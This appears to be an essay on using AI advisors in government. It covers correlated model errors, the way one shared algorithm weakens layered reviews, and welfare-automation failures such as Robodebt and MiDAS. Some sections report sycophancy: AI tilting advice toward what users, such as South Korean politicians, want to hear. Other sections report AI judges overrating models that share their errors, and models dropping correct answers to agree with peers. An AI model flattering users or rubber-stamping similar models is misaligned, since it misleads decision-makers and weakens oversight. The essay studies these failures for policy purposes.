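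Participants in a smaller laboratory version said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and four of those groups again beat the whole auditorium. But the questions had factual answers, and nobody gained by misleading the others. The same method might improve an estimate of a policy's cost, but it probably would not help with a dispute over who should pay.

In another trial of the pilot experiment's materials, 87 percent of students who read all the facts alone chose the best candidate. Only 62 percent of the groups with divided information did so, even when one member had favoured him from the start. When everything relevant is in writing, a government may therefore get a better decision from a single careful reader, which could be an AI system, than from a committee whose members each know only a part.

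The housing officer's knowledge is not written down, so the ministry would do better to invite her than to invite five more people who have read the same file. It would also do better to ask her what she knows before the minister gives an opinion.

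## What is lost when many advisors become one AI?

Even a committee that makes poor use of its members' knowledge gives a minister several judgments to compare. If one AI replaces the committee, she gets a single judgment, which may well be better than any of theirs. What she loses depends on how correlated the advisors' mistakes were.

### Condorcet's condition

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If the members make errors independently, the majority is more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. With three such advisors, each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, and with nine it is right 90 percent of the time.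 If all nine repeat an AI summary that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time.

Compulsory approvals depend on independence in the same way. In the earlier two-reviewer example, each reviewer passes 30 percent of bad proposals, so two independent reviewers both pass 9 percent. Let *p* be the share of bad proposals that each reviewer passes, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The chance that a bad proposal passes both is then

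*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to the example and does the same for good proposals, of which each reviewer passes 80 percent.

| Correlation of errors (*r*) | Bad proposals that pass both | First reviewer's misses that the second catches | Good proposals that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 64% |
| 0.39 | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 28% | 74% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 80% |

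Correlation also makes the second reviewer block fewer good proposals. At *r* = 0.6, she blocks 40 percent as many bad proposals as an independent reviewer would, and 40 percent as many good ones, but her review takes just as long. Two offices that consult the same AI can therefore have the full delay of two reviews while losing most of the protection from the second review.

How much the officials lose depends on how closely they follow the AI. A correlation of *r* = 1 means that both accept its verdict every time. The correlation is lower if either sometimes overrules it.

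### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two offices that run the same model are close to the bottom row of the table. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a computer program worked. When they ran the same model repeatedly with some randomness in its answers, the errors across runs had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority answer from three such runs barely reduced the loss from mistakes.

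Using different models helped. Among models with publicly available weights, pairs from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. But Li and Hai measure correlation between hidden scores that they infer from the votes, and this correlation is higher than the *r* in the formula above. If each reviewer passes 30 percent of bad proposals, 0.6 on their scale corresponds to an *r* of about 0.39. About 17 percent of bad proposals would pass both reviewers, nearly twice the 9 percent that would pass two independent reviewers.

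Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly and also got 0.39. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With nine models, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent voters. The formula can never give more than 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a huge panel would be equivalent to fewer than three. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

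Using models from different companies made little difference. Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of the shared "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.44 on a separate task with fixed answers. A human committee also falls well short of Condorcet's ideal of independent voters, because people's errors were correlated too. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters.

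More accurate models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model therefore catches a smaller proportion of the first one's mistakes, although there are fewer mistakes to catch.

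Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A government that used one AI to audit another could get an overly favourable report for the same reason.

Different models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same material. During Japan's lower house election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party voters with various policy views should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the models overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party, which the researchers attributed to the sources the models could access. If a cabinet gave 32 AI advisors the same approved list of sources, as the UAE's may,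 the advisors could have a similar problem even if each ran on a different model.

A human reviewer is not fully independent of an AI either, since models learn from what people write. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models with those of a human forecasting community. Before ChatGPT's release, the community tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, although the comparison covered only five. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77 with one another, but part of that is unavoidable, because almost everyone errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had since influenced the community's forecasts. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this result is weak evidence that people resist a shared AI's influence.

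### Many offices, one algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. An obvious danger is that they all fail at once when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a change, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

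In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Suppose the first firm hires the algorithm's top candidate. If the second firm uses the algorithm too, it gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranks the applicants itself, it usually gets its own first choice, and the top candidate on a slightly less accurate list can be better than the second candidate on the shared one. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm whatever the other does, because a more accurate list clearly helps whichever firm picks first. Both then adopt it, and together they can end up with worse hires than if neither had.

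Two papers suggest that the danger is smaller than this sounds. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be as accurate as many separate ones, or more so. In one version of its simulations, all the firms use one system that combines many independent estimates of each applicant, which gives them far more information than a single shared estimate would. On this view, a government should worry more about how many independent judgments go into a system than about how many offices use it.

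That reply addresses average accuracy, but a mistake that advisors share also leaves the people it harms with fewer alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. But the result shows that applying to another firm helps little when the screening systems agree.

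### Disagreement that a user can see

A single answer also hides how much disagreement there would have been. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a good panel should look divided. They call a panel split if at least two advisors take each side. If *K* independent advisors are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of a split is

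1 − *p*^(*K*−1) · (*Kq* + *p*) − *q*^(*K*−1) · (*Kp* + *q*).

The formula subtracts the chances that at most one advisor is wrong and that at most one is right. If twenty advisors are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. But all twenty are right only 12 percent of the time, and exactly one is wrong 27 percent of the time. In the other 61 percent of cases, the user sees a split. A minister who took every split as proof of bad advice would usually be wrong.

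As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a split become more likely, and Sasahara and colleagues compared how fast. If each advisor is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, adding one to a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*) and the chance of near-agreement by roughly *p*. The two factors are equal when 4*q* = *p*, which means each advisor is right 80 percent of the time. Below 80 percent, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, at 14 advisors if each is right 70 percent of the time and at 6 if each is right 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent or above, this never happens. A larger panel still has a more accurate majority at 70 percent, so the 80 percent boundary does not mark the point at which advice becomes trustworthy.

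The size of the majority is also useful information. If 14 advisors are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time on average, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8–6. A minister who receives only the winning answer cannot tell an 8–6 vote from a 13–1 vote, so she doesn't know which decisions deserve another look.

All these figures assume independent errors. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, advisors with correlated errors disagreed less often, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9.1 percent of the items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Showing ministers several AI opinions could therefore give them false confidence.

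*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. Each of the 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read the advice, and then gave a final answer.

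The participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. On the dating task, median final accuracy was 68 percent with three AIs and 64 percent with one. Panel size did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task, and participants with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than those with one on any task.

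Unanimity had a large effect. The table shows how often participants kept a correct first answer when most of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, 2–1 | Five AIs, unanimous | Five AIs, 4–1 | Five AIs, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 44% | 62% | 67% |

On every task, people were much more likely to keep a correct answer when one of three AIs dissented than when all three agreed. The results for five AIs are less certain. Only the income task showed a significant difference between unanimous and 3–2 panels.

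Unanimity also helped people who had started out wrong. On the income task, they switched to the correct answer 90 percent of the time when three AIs agreed and 46 percent of the time when the AIs split. Dissent protected correct minority opinions but also made people less likely to accept good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Participants who at first disagreed with the three-AI majority ended up right 53 to 57 percent of the time after unanimous advice and 47 to 51 percent after split advice.

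The advisors were much simpler than the systems that governments are adopting. Each was a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no rules, and Tsuchiya and Baba selected trees that were right on exactly 70 percent of the test cases. The trees came from a single model trained on the same 500 examples, so they were not independent. A language model wrote up their reasons, but the advisors couldn't answer questions or respond to each other. The participants were also unfamiliar with these subjects and spent under an hour on 50 predictions. An experienced minister might take more notice of a dissenting argument, or be quicker to dismiss one she had heard before.

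### Telling people what they want to hear

In October 2026, politicians in South Korea showed how easily one AI system can supply both sides of an argument. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new law enforcement bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to attend cabinet meetings. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from these meetings. When the investigation agency's chief attended on 20 October, the opposition objected that his agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers.

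The next day, Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini". According to the answer he shared from Google's AI assistant, excluding the agency heads would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority.

His opponents then asked Gemini themselves. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reported several of the answers they got. Kim Jae-won of the main opposition party said he got a warning that attendance could make the investigators look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Another colleague, Na Kyung-won, got a similar warning and accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader said Gemini's answer supported resuming Lee's suspended criminal trials. Lee Jun-seok,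 who used to lead a smaller party, asked why the country didn't just replace the president with Gemini.

President Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong about basic facts and logic. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee "was not asking AI about how to govern" and had only used it to check facts about the law.

The spokesman's distinction is fair, because the law could allow an official to attend even if attendance would damage trust in investigators. But Lee's post went beyond the text of the law. Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, reported that Lee called the demand to exclude the agency heads "a sophistry" and said that blocking the plan would put investigators outside democratic control. A good legal advisor would probably have told him that attendance was lawful and then explained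 why earlier governments had avoided it.

The dispute is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems, because the politicians asked different questions. Chance may also have played a part. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who note that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. A proper test would put the same question to the same model many times and vary only what the user seems to want.

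*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how sycophancy affects advice. In the model, the AI knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well served, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the housing minister hopes the mismatched addresses indicate fraud, and that the true chance is one in two. The AI always reports fraud when there is fraud, but it also reports fraud half the time when there is none. If it reports no fraud, she can be certain there is none. If it reports fraud, the chance that there is fraud is only two-thirds. A trusting minister would be certain of fraud and go ahead. A minister who understood the AI's bias would correct for it, but she would still know less than if she had an honest advisor. Egorov and Sonin find both effects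 in their model, where naive users mistake accommodation for information and sophisticated users learn less.

Presidents may be especially vulnerable to AI that reinforces their views. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Ambitious aides do this too, but a president can often guess what an aide stands to gain. He may find it harder to notice that his own wording has shaped a chatbot's answer.

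Sycophancy affects a group of offices differently from an ordinary shared error. If a finance ministry wants to save money and a housing ministry wants to avoid complaints, a sycophantic AI may give them opposite advice. They would keep disagreeing, as the Korean politicians did, but neither would learn much from the AI. If three reviewing bodies already favour a proposal, the same AI could encourage all three. The protection then fails when it is most needed, because nobody has a reason to object.

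AI advisors can also give in to one another. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which language models answered a question correctly alone but adopted a wrong answer when they saw simulated peers agree on it. The models made fewer of these errors when a peer argued for the correct answer. If several AIs discuss a proposal before advising a cabinet, the cabinet could therefore miss some of the disagreement it needs to see.

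The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that powerful people need to be part of a network that holds them to account, whether or not they use AI. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she also said that when an answer is hard to get, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. Her first suggestion is better supported than her second. In Kohli's panel of American, Chinese and French models, one of the most correlated pairs was a French model and a Chinese one. In South Korea, an opposition that could ask its own questions in public probably did more to expose the gaps in Lee's answer than a second model would have.

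### When is one good advisor better?

One accurate advisor can beat a whole panel of weaker ones, and correlation makes this more likely. Nine independent advisors who are each right 70 percent of the time have a majority that is right 90 percent of the time, so a single AI would have to do better than that. If the advisors' errors are correlated, a larger panel stops helping. Li and Hai give the accuracy that a very large panel approaches as

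Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and *ρ* is the correlation on their scale. At *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.6, the result is about 75 percent. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time would beat any number of such advisors.

Kohli's results are consistent with this. The best single model was 0.2 points less accurate than the panel on one set of sentences, a difference within the noise, and 6.5 and 2.5 points more accurate on two others. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best model. A government choosing an advisor on tax policy may wait years to find out whether the advice was right, and the outcome may depend on many things besides the advice.

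Average accuracy also doesn't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose an AI and a group of caseworkers each wrongly stop 50 of 1,000 payments. The caseworkers' mistakes might be spread across the country, and a household could often get a different answer from another caseworker. If the AI misreads plot numbers, its 50 mistakes might all fall on rural households, and asking again would not help them. But a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct once somebody looks for it.

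Less accurate advisors can also be useful, even if they are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI. Suppose an AI that is right 95 percent of the time recommends stopping the payments, and three officials who are each right 70 percent of the time all object. If all four make errors independently and the two answers were equally likely at the start, the AI's recommendation alone gives odds of 19 to 1 that it is right. Each official's objection divides those odds by 7/3, which leaves about 1.5 to 1. The minister should still think the AI is more likely to be right, but with about 60 percent confidence instead of 95. A fourth such objection would make the AI more likely to be wrong than right.

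If the three officials had read only another summary from the same AI, she would learn almost nothing from their views. If they had looked at the databases themselves, 60 percent confidence would be too low to stop payments to thousands of families, but probably high enough to change the layout of a form.

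## What happened when automation replaced human review?

The example of the housing minister who stops payments because two databases don't match resembles real cases. Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to automatically accuse benefit recipients whose records didn't match, without most of the checks that staff used to make. The Dutch tax office used software to help choose which families to investigate.

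Australia's system did simple arithmetic, Michigan's compared database entries, and the Dutch one used a statistical model to score applications. None was AI in the modern sense, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a current language model would be. They are better evidence of what happens when a government drops a human check and relies on the remaining checks to catch mistakes.

### Australia's Robodebt

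Australia bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight. Its Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with their tax records, and staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, usually used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could spread annual income evenly over the period only after trying every other way of finding the real figures.

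The scheme that became known as Robodebt began in 2015 and dropped the request to the employer. People had to find their own payslips, some five years old. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's annual total, the software averaged that total.

A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and bill her for an overpayment, even though her payroll records would show that she earned nothing in those fortnights.

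A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that officials had reason to expect most people not to respond, because only about 40 percent made contact during trials in 2015. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

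In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures when people did not respond. The faulty rule could therefore do harm without software, but staff could not have applied it to nearly as many people. The online system sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases staff used to investigate in a year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

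Some officials knew about the error before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that reached cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said income would be assessed the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff while the proposal was being drafted. It cleared four of the six people it investigated.

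The public noticed the errors soon after the letters went out in large numbers in September 2016. By December the media were reporting debts that were plainly wrong, and the country's main body for welfare charities had written to the minister to explain that averaging was causing them, but the scheme lasted almost three more years.

Several checks could have stopped it sooner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and concluded that April that the debts were accurate on the information available. Meers and colleagues, who worked in his office, repeated this view in July. Ministers then used the ombudsman's report to answer their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman's office. It did not refer her or Withnell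 for prosecution because too much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times reported that the rulings were unpublished and that the commission found a government appeal would have made them public. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the government never had the firm finalise the advice. In 2019 a Federal Court case finally led the government to seek advice from its top legal adviser, the solicitor-general, who concluded in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. That advice led the government to settle a second case, and in November it abandoned debts based on averaging alone.

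The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and later agreed to refund it. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Some of the money is for bereaved people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a debt had contributed. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The court expects the last payments in July 2028.

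### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. The software looked for claims that did not match employers' records, then sent questions to the claimants' online mailboxes, which people who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that claimants had 10 days to answer before a letter charged them with fraud, and another 30 days to appeal before the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. In most cases no staff member looked at the evidence or judged whether the person had meant to deceive.

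Steve Gray, a lawyer for unemployed workers, noticed the sudden rise in fraud accusations. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, and that the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, after almost two years.

The error rates often quoted for MiDAS, 93 percent for automated cases and 44 percent for cases with some human involvement, come from different stages of the agency's review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93 percent when the agency had examined only some of the automated cases. In the final figures, which SBAM published, the error rate for automated cases is below 93 percent.

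| Fraud findings that nobody had appealed | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by the computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore 85 percent with 44 percent, but even this gap doesn't measure the value of human review, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that the second group involved both staff work and contact with the claimant. People the agency could reach may have differed from those who never saw its questions, and cases that needed an investigator may have had stronger or more complicated evidence. The figures also leave out anyone staff cleared before making a finding, so they cannot show how many innocent people each process accused per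 hundred it flagged.

A reversal also does not always mean that the person was innocent. The Michigan agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals among the cases that involved staff. In 72 percent of them, the agency had spread wages evenly over a three-month quarter and inferred that the person had worked while claiming benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to cooperate, so it probably cleared some people who had cheated.

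About a third of the staff cases reviewed by that point were reversed. Staff had applied the same averaging rule as the software or accepted its results. Their errors were correlated with the software's because both followed the agency's instructions.

Appeals caught few of the mistakes. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the accusations, while the other 62,784 were never appealed. The agency eventually reversed 70 percent of the unappealed cases.

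In August 2017 the agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. Some of the people it had accused also sued for the wider damage to their finances. They waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefits, but officials still examined those with high scores. For some years, the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the tax office also admitted to selecting 11,000 people for extra checks because of their ethnic origin or dual nationality.

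Selective checking can harm a minority even if every mistake it finds is real. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 10 percent of the families in each group made an error on a form. If officials check 20 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other, they will find 200 errors in the first and 40 in the second. The first group then appears five times as careless, which seems to justify checking it more.

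Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the penalties made the harm much worse. The office stopped their benefits and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes. Families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected parents.

The model was only partly to blame. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes testimony that "They were not automated decisions." The harsh repayment demands began years before the risk model and would have ruined families no matter how officials had selected them. The model's contribution was to direct more of the harm at people with foreign backgrounds.

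The National Ombudsman had warned about the government's harsh approach to fraud since 2010, but the cabinet and parliament did little. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and a second inquiry produced the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") (2024). According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the second inquiry found that the tax office had acted unlawfully, parliament and the cabinet had failed the public, and the courts had offered no protection.

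There were many veto points, and judges in particular had the power to overturn demands. But the inquiry described a political climate so hostile to suspected fraudsters that the abuses went largely unnoticed for years. Institutions that share an assumption can fail together, much as AI models trained on the same material can. The families also lacked a court willing to look closely at the reasons for a decision, which had helped rejected applicants for Swiss citizenship.

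The compensation scheme has also had errors. When the government began compensating parents, it thought its own records were incomplete, so it chose to believe those who said they had never received a letter. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) covered a report in the newspaper NRC that around 20,000 parents may have received compensation wrongly. The ministry did not explicitly deny this and said it could not tell without reassessing every file. A quick and generous process was easy to defend after the earlier harm, but it shows that dropping checks can also produce mistakes in citizens' favour.

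### Sweden's breast-screening trial

The strongest counterevidence comes from Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that one may spot a cancer the other misses. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Unlike the welfare systems, it used image-recognition AI.

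Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. Because assignment was random, the groups should have had nearly the same underlying risk of cancer, unlike the two groups in Michigan.

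In earlier results, the AI method detected 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). For 100,000 women, that reduction would mean about 112,000 readings instead of 200,000. But detecting more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. The researchers also needed to know whether the method missed harmful cancers.

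In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI method and 1.76 per 1,000 with two human readers, so the rate was 12 percent lower with AI.

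The numbers are too small to confirm the improvement that headlines reported. The rates amount to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95 percent range from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial mainly tested whether AI was worse by more than a preset margin, and it was not. AusDoc also reports 27 percent fewer interval cancers outside the usually less aggressive luminal A type, which is encouraging but rests on even fewer cases. ecancer reports that the AI method did not raise the rate of false positives, which are worrying results in healthy women.

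Cutting reading by 44 percent while maintaining the quality of screening would be a large gain even if AI prevented no interval cancers. Radiologists are scarce, and rereading low-risk scans takes time they could spend on patients with symptoms. In this case, the second reader's review of most scans was friction that provided too little protection to justify the time it took.

The trial has limits as a model for government. A radiologist still read every scan, so it did not test AI on its own. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they got, so it cannot show how much of the extra detection came from each.

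### Maven and the school in Minab

A more recent case involves acceleration in war, and people still dispute its causes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours.

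The military was using Palantir's targeting system, Maven. According to press reports, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

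Both the officials and Palantir could be right. The software could have worked as designed and still passed on an old record, while the pace left nobody time to compare it with a new photograph. But analysts with several hours might have used the same old images, so the reported causes do not show that a slower process would have saved the school. As with the rushed drug reviews, speed is a plausible cause but is hard to separate from the others.

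In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. The military had not officially accepted responsibility. An AI that looks for recent signs of civilians could be a useful extra check if it uses newer information than the system proposing targets. If both use the same database, it would probably repeat the mistake.

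### Why did Sweden's reform work?

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers, which usually become apparent within a few years, and compare the number in each group. The welfare agencies used measures that counted mistakes as successes. When an Australian paid a debt she didn't owe, the government recorded the payment as money recovered. A false accusation in Michigan added to the number of fraudsters caught. These figures would have improved as the software made more of these mistakes, at least until people began to complain.

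The remaining reviewer in Sweden was also better placed to catch errors than those in Australia and Michigan. The Swedish radiologist had the scan and could see a tumour that the AI had scored as low risk. She was not fully independent, since she also had the AI's assessment, and people who supervise software often defer to it. Australia's ombudsman, however, relied on the officials he was investigating for much of his evidence, and Michigan's staff worked with the same quarterly wage data the computer had used.

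Appeals explain less of the difference. A woman whose radiologist misses a tumour can't object, because she doesn't know it is there. Counting errors across the whole group protected the women in the trial. In the benefits cases, the accused person was often the only one who knew the missing fact, such as the month her job ended. An appeal let her supply it only if she had received the letter, understood the calculation and felt able to challenge the government. Australia's debt notices did not explain how the software had reached its figure. Compliance officers used to ask the person or her employer before making a decision, which protected people who would never have appealed.

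Other explanations are possible. MASAI's software was much more sophisticated, and its researchers wanted to find cancer, whereas the Australian government wanted savings. Benefits software that works well attracts no inquiries, so these cases cannot show how often automation fails.

An AI system could now restore some of the checking that Robodebt removed. It could write to each employer, read the payslips and detect that a student stopped work in June. That would make it practical to check everyone, but the system could also send unlawful demands faster if its instructions still allowed income averaging.

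The Australian government could have tested averaging before it sent the letters. Staff had already investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and many of those files should have contained people's actual fortnightly earnings. The department could have run the averaging rule on a random sample of them and counted how often it produced a debt the payroll records did not support. According to the Royal Commission, the government launched the online system without properly evaluating even its own trials.

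## Does AI weaken officials' power to object and refuse?

Raising the Robodebt debts by hand would have taken so much staff time that compliance officers could have stopped the scheme by refusing to do the work. A mass refusal was unlikely, since staff applied the faulty rule in the manual version. But once software was sending the letters, a refusal would have had little effect.

### Many hands

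A ruler who wants to jail opponents or ignore an election result needs soldiers, police and clerks to do the work. If enough of them refuse, the plan fails. AI that can do their jobs would remove this limit on power.

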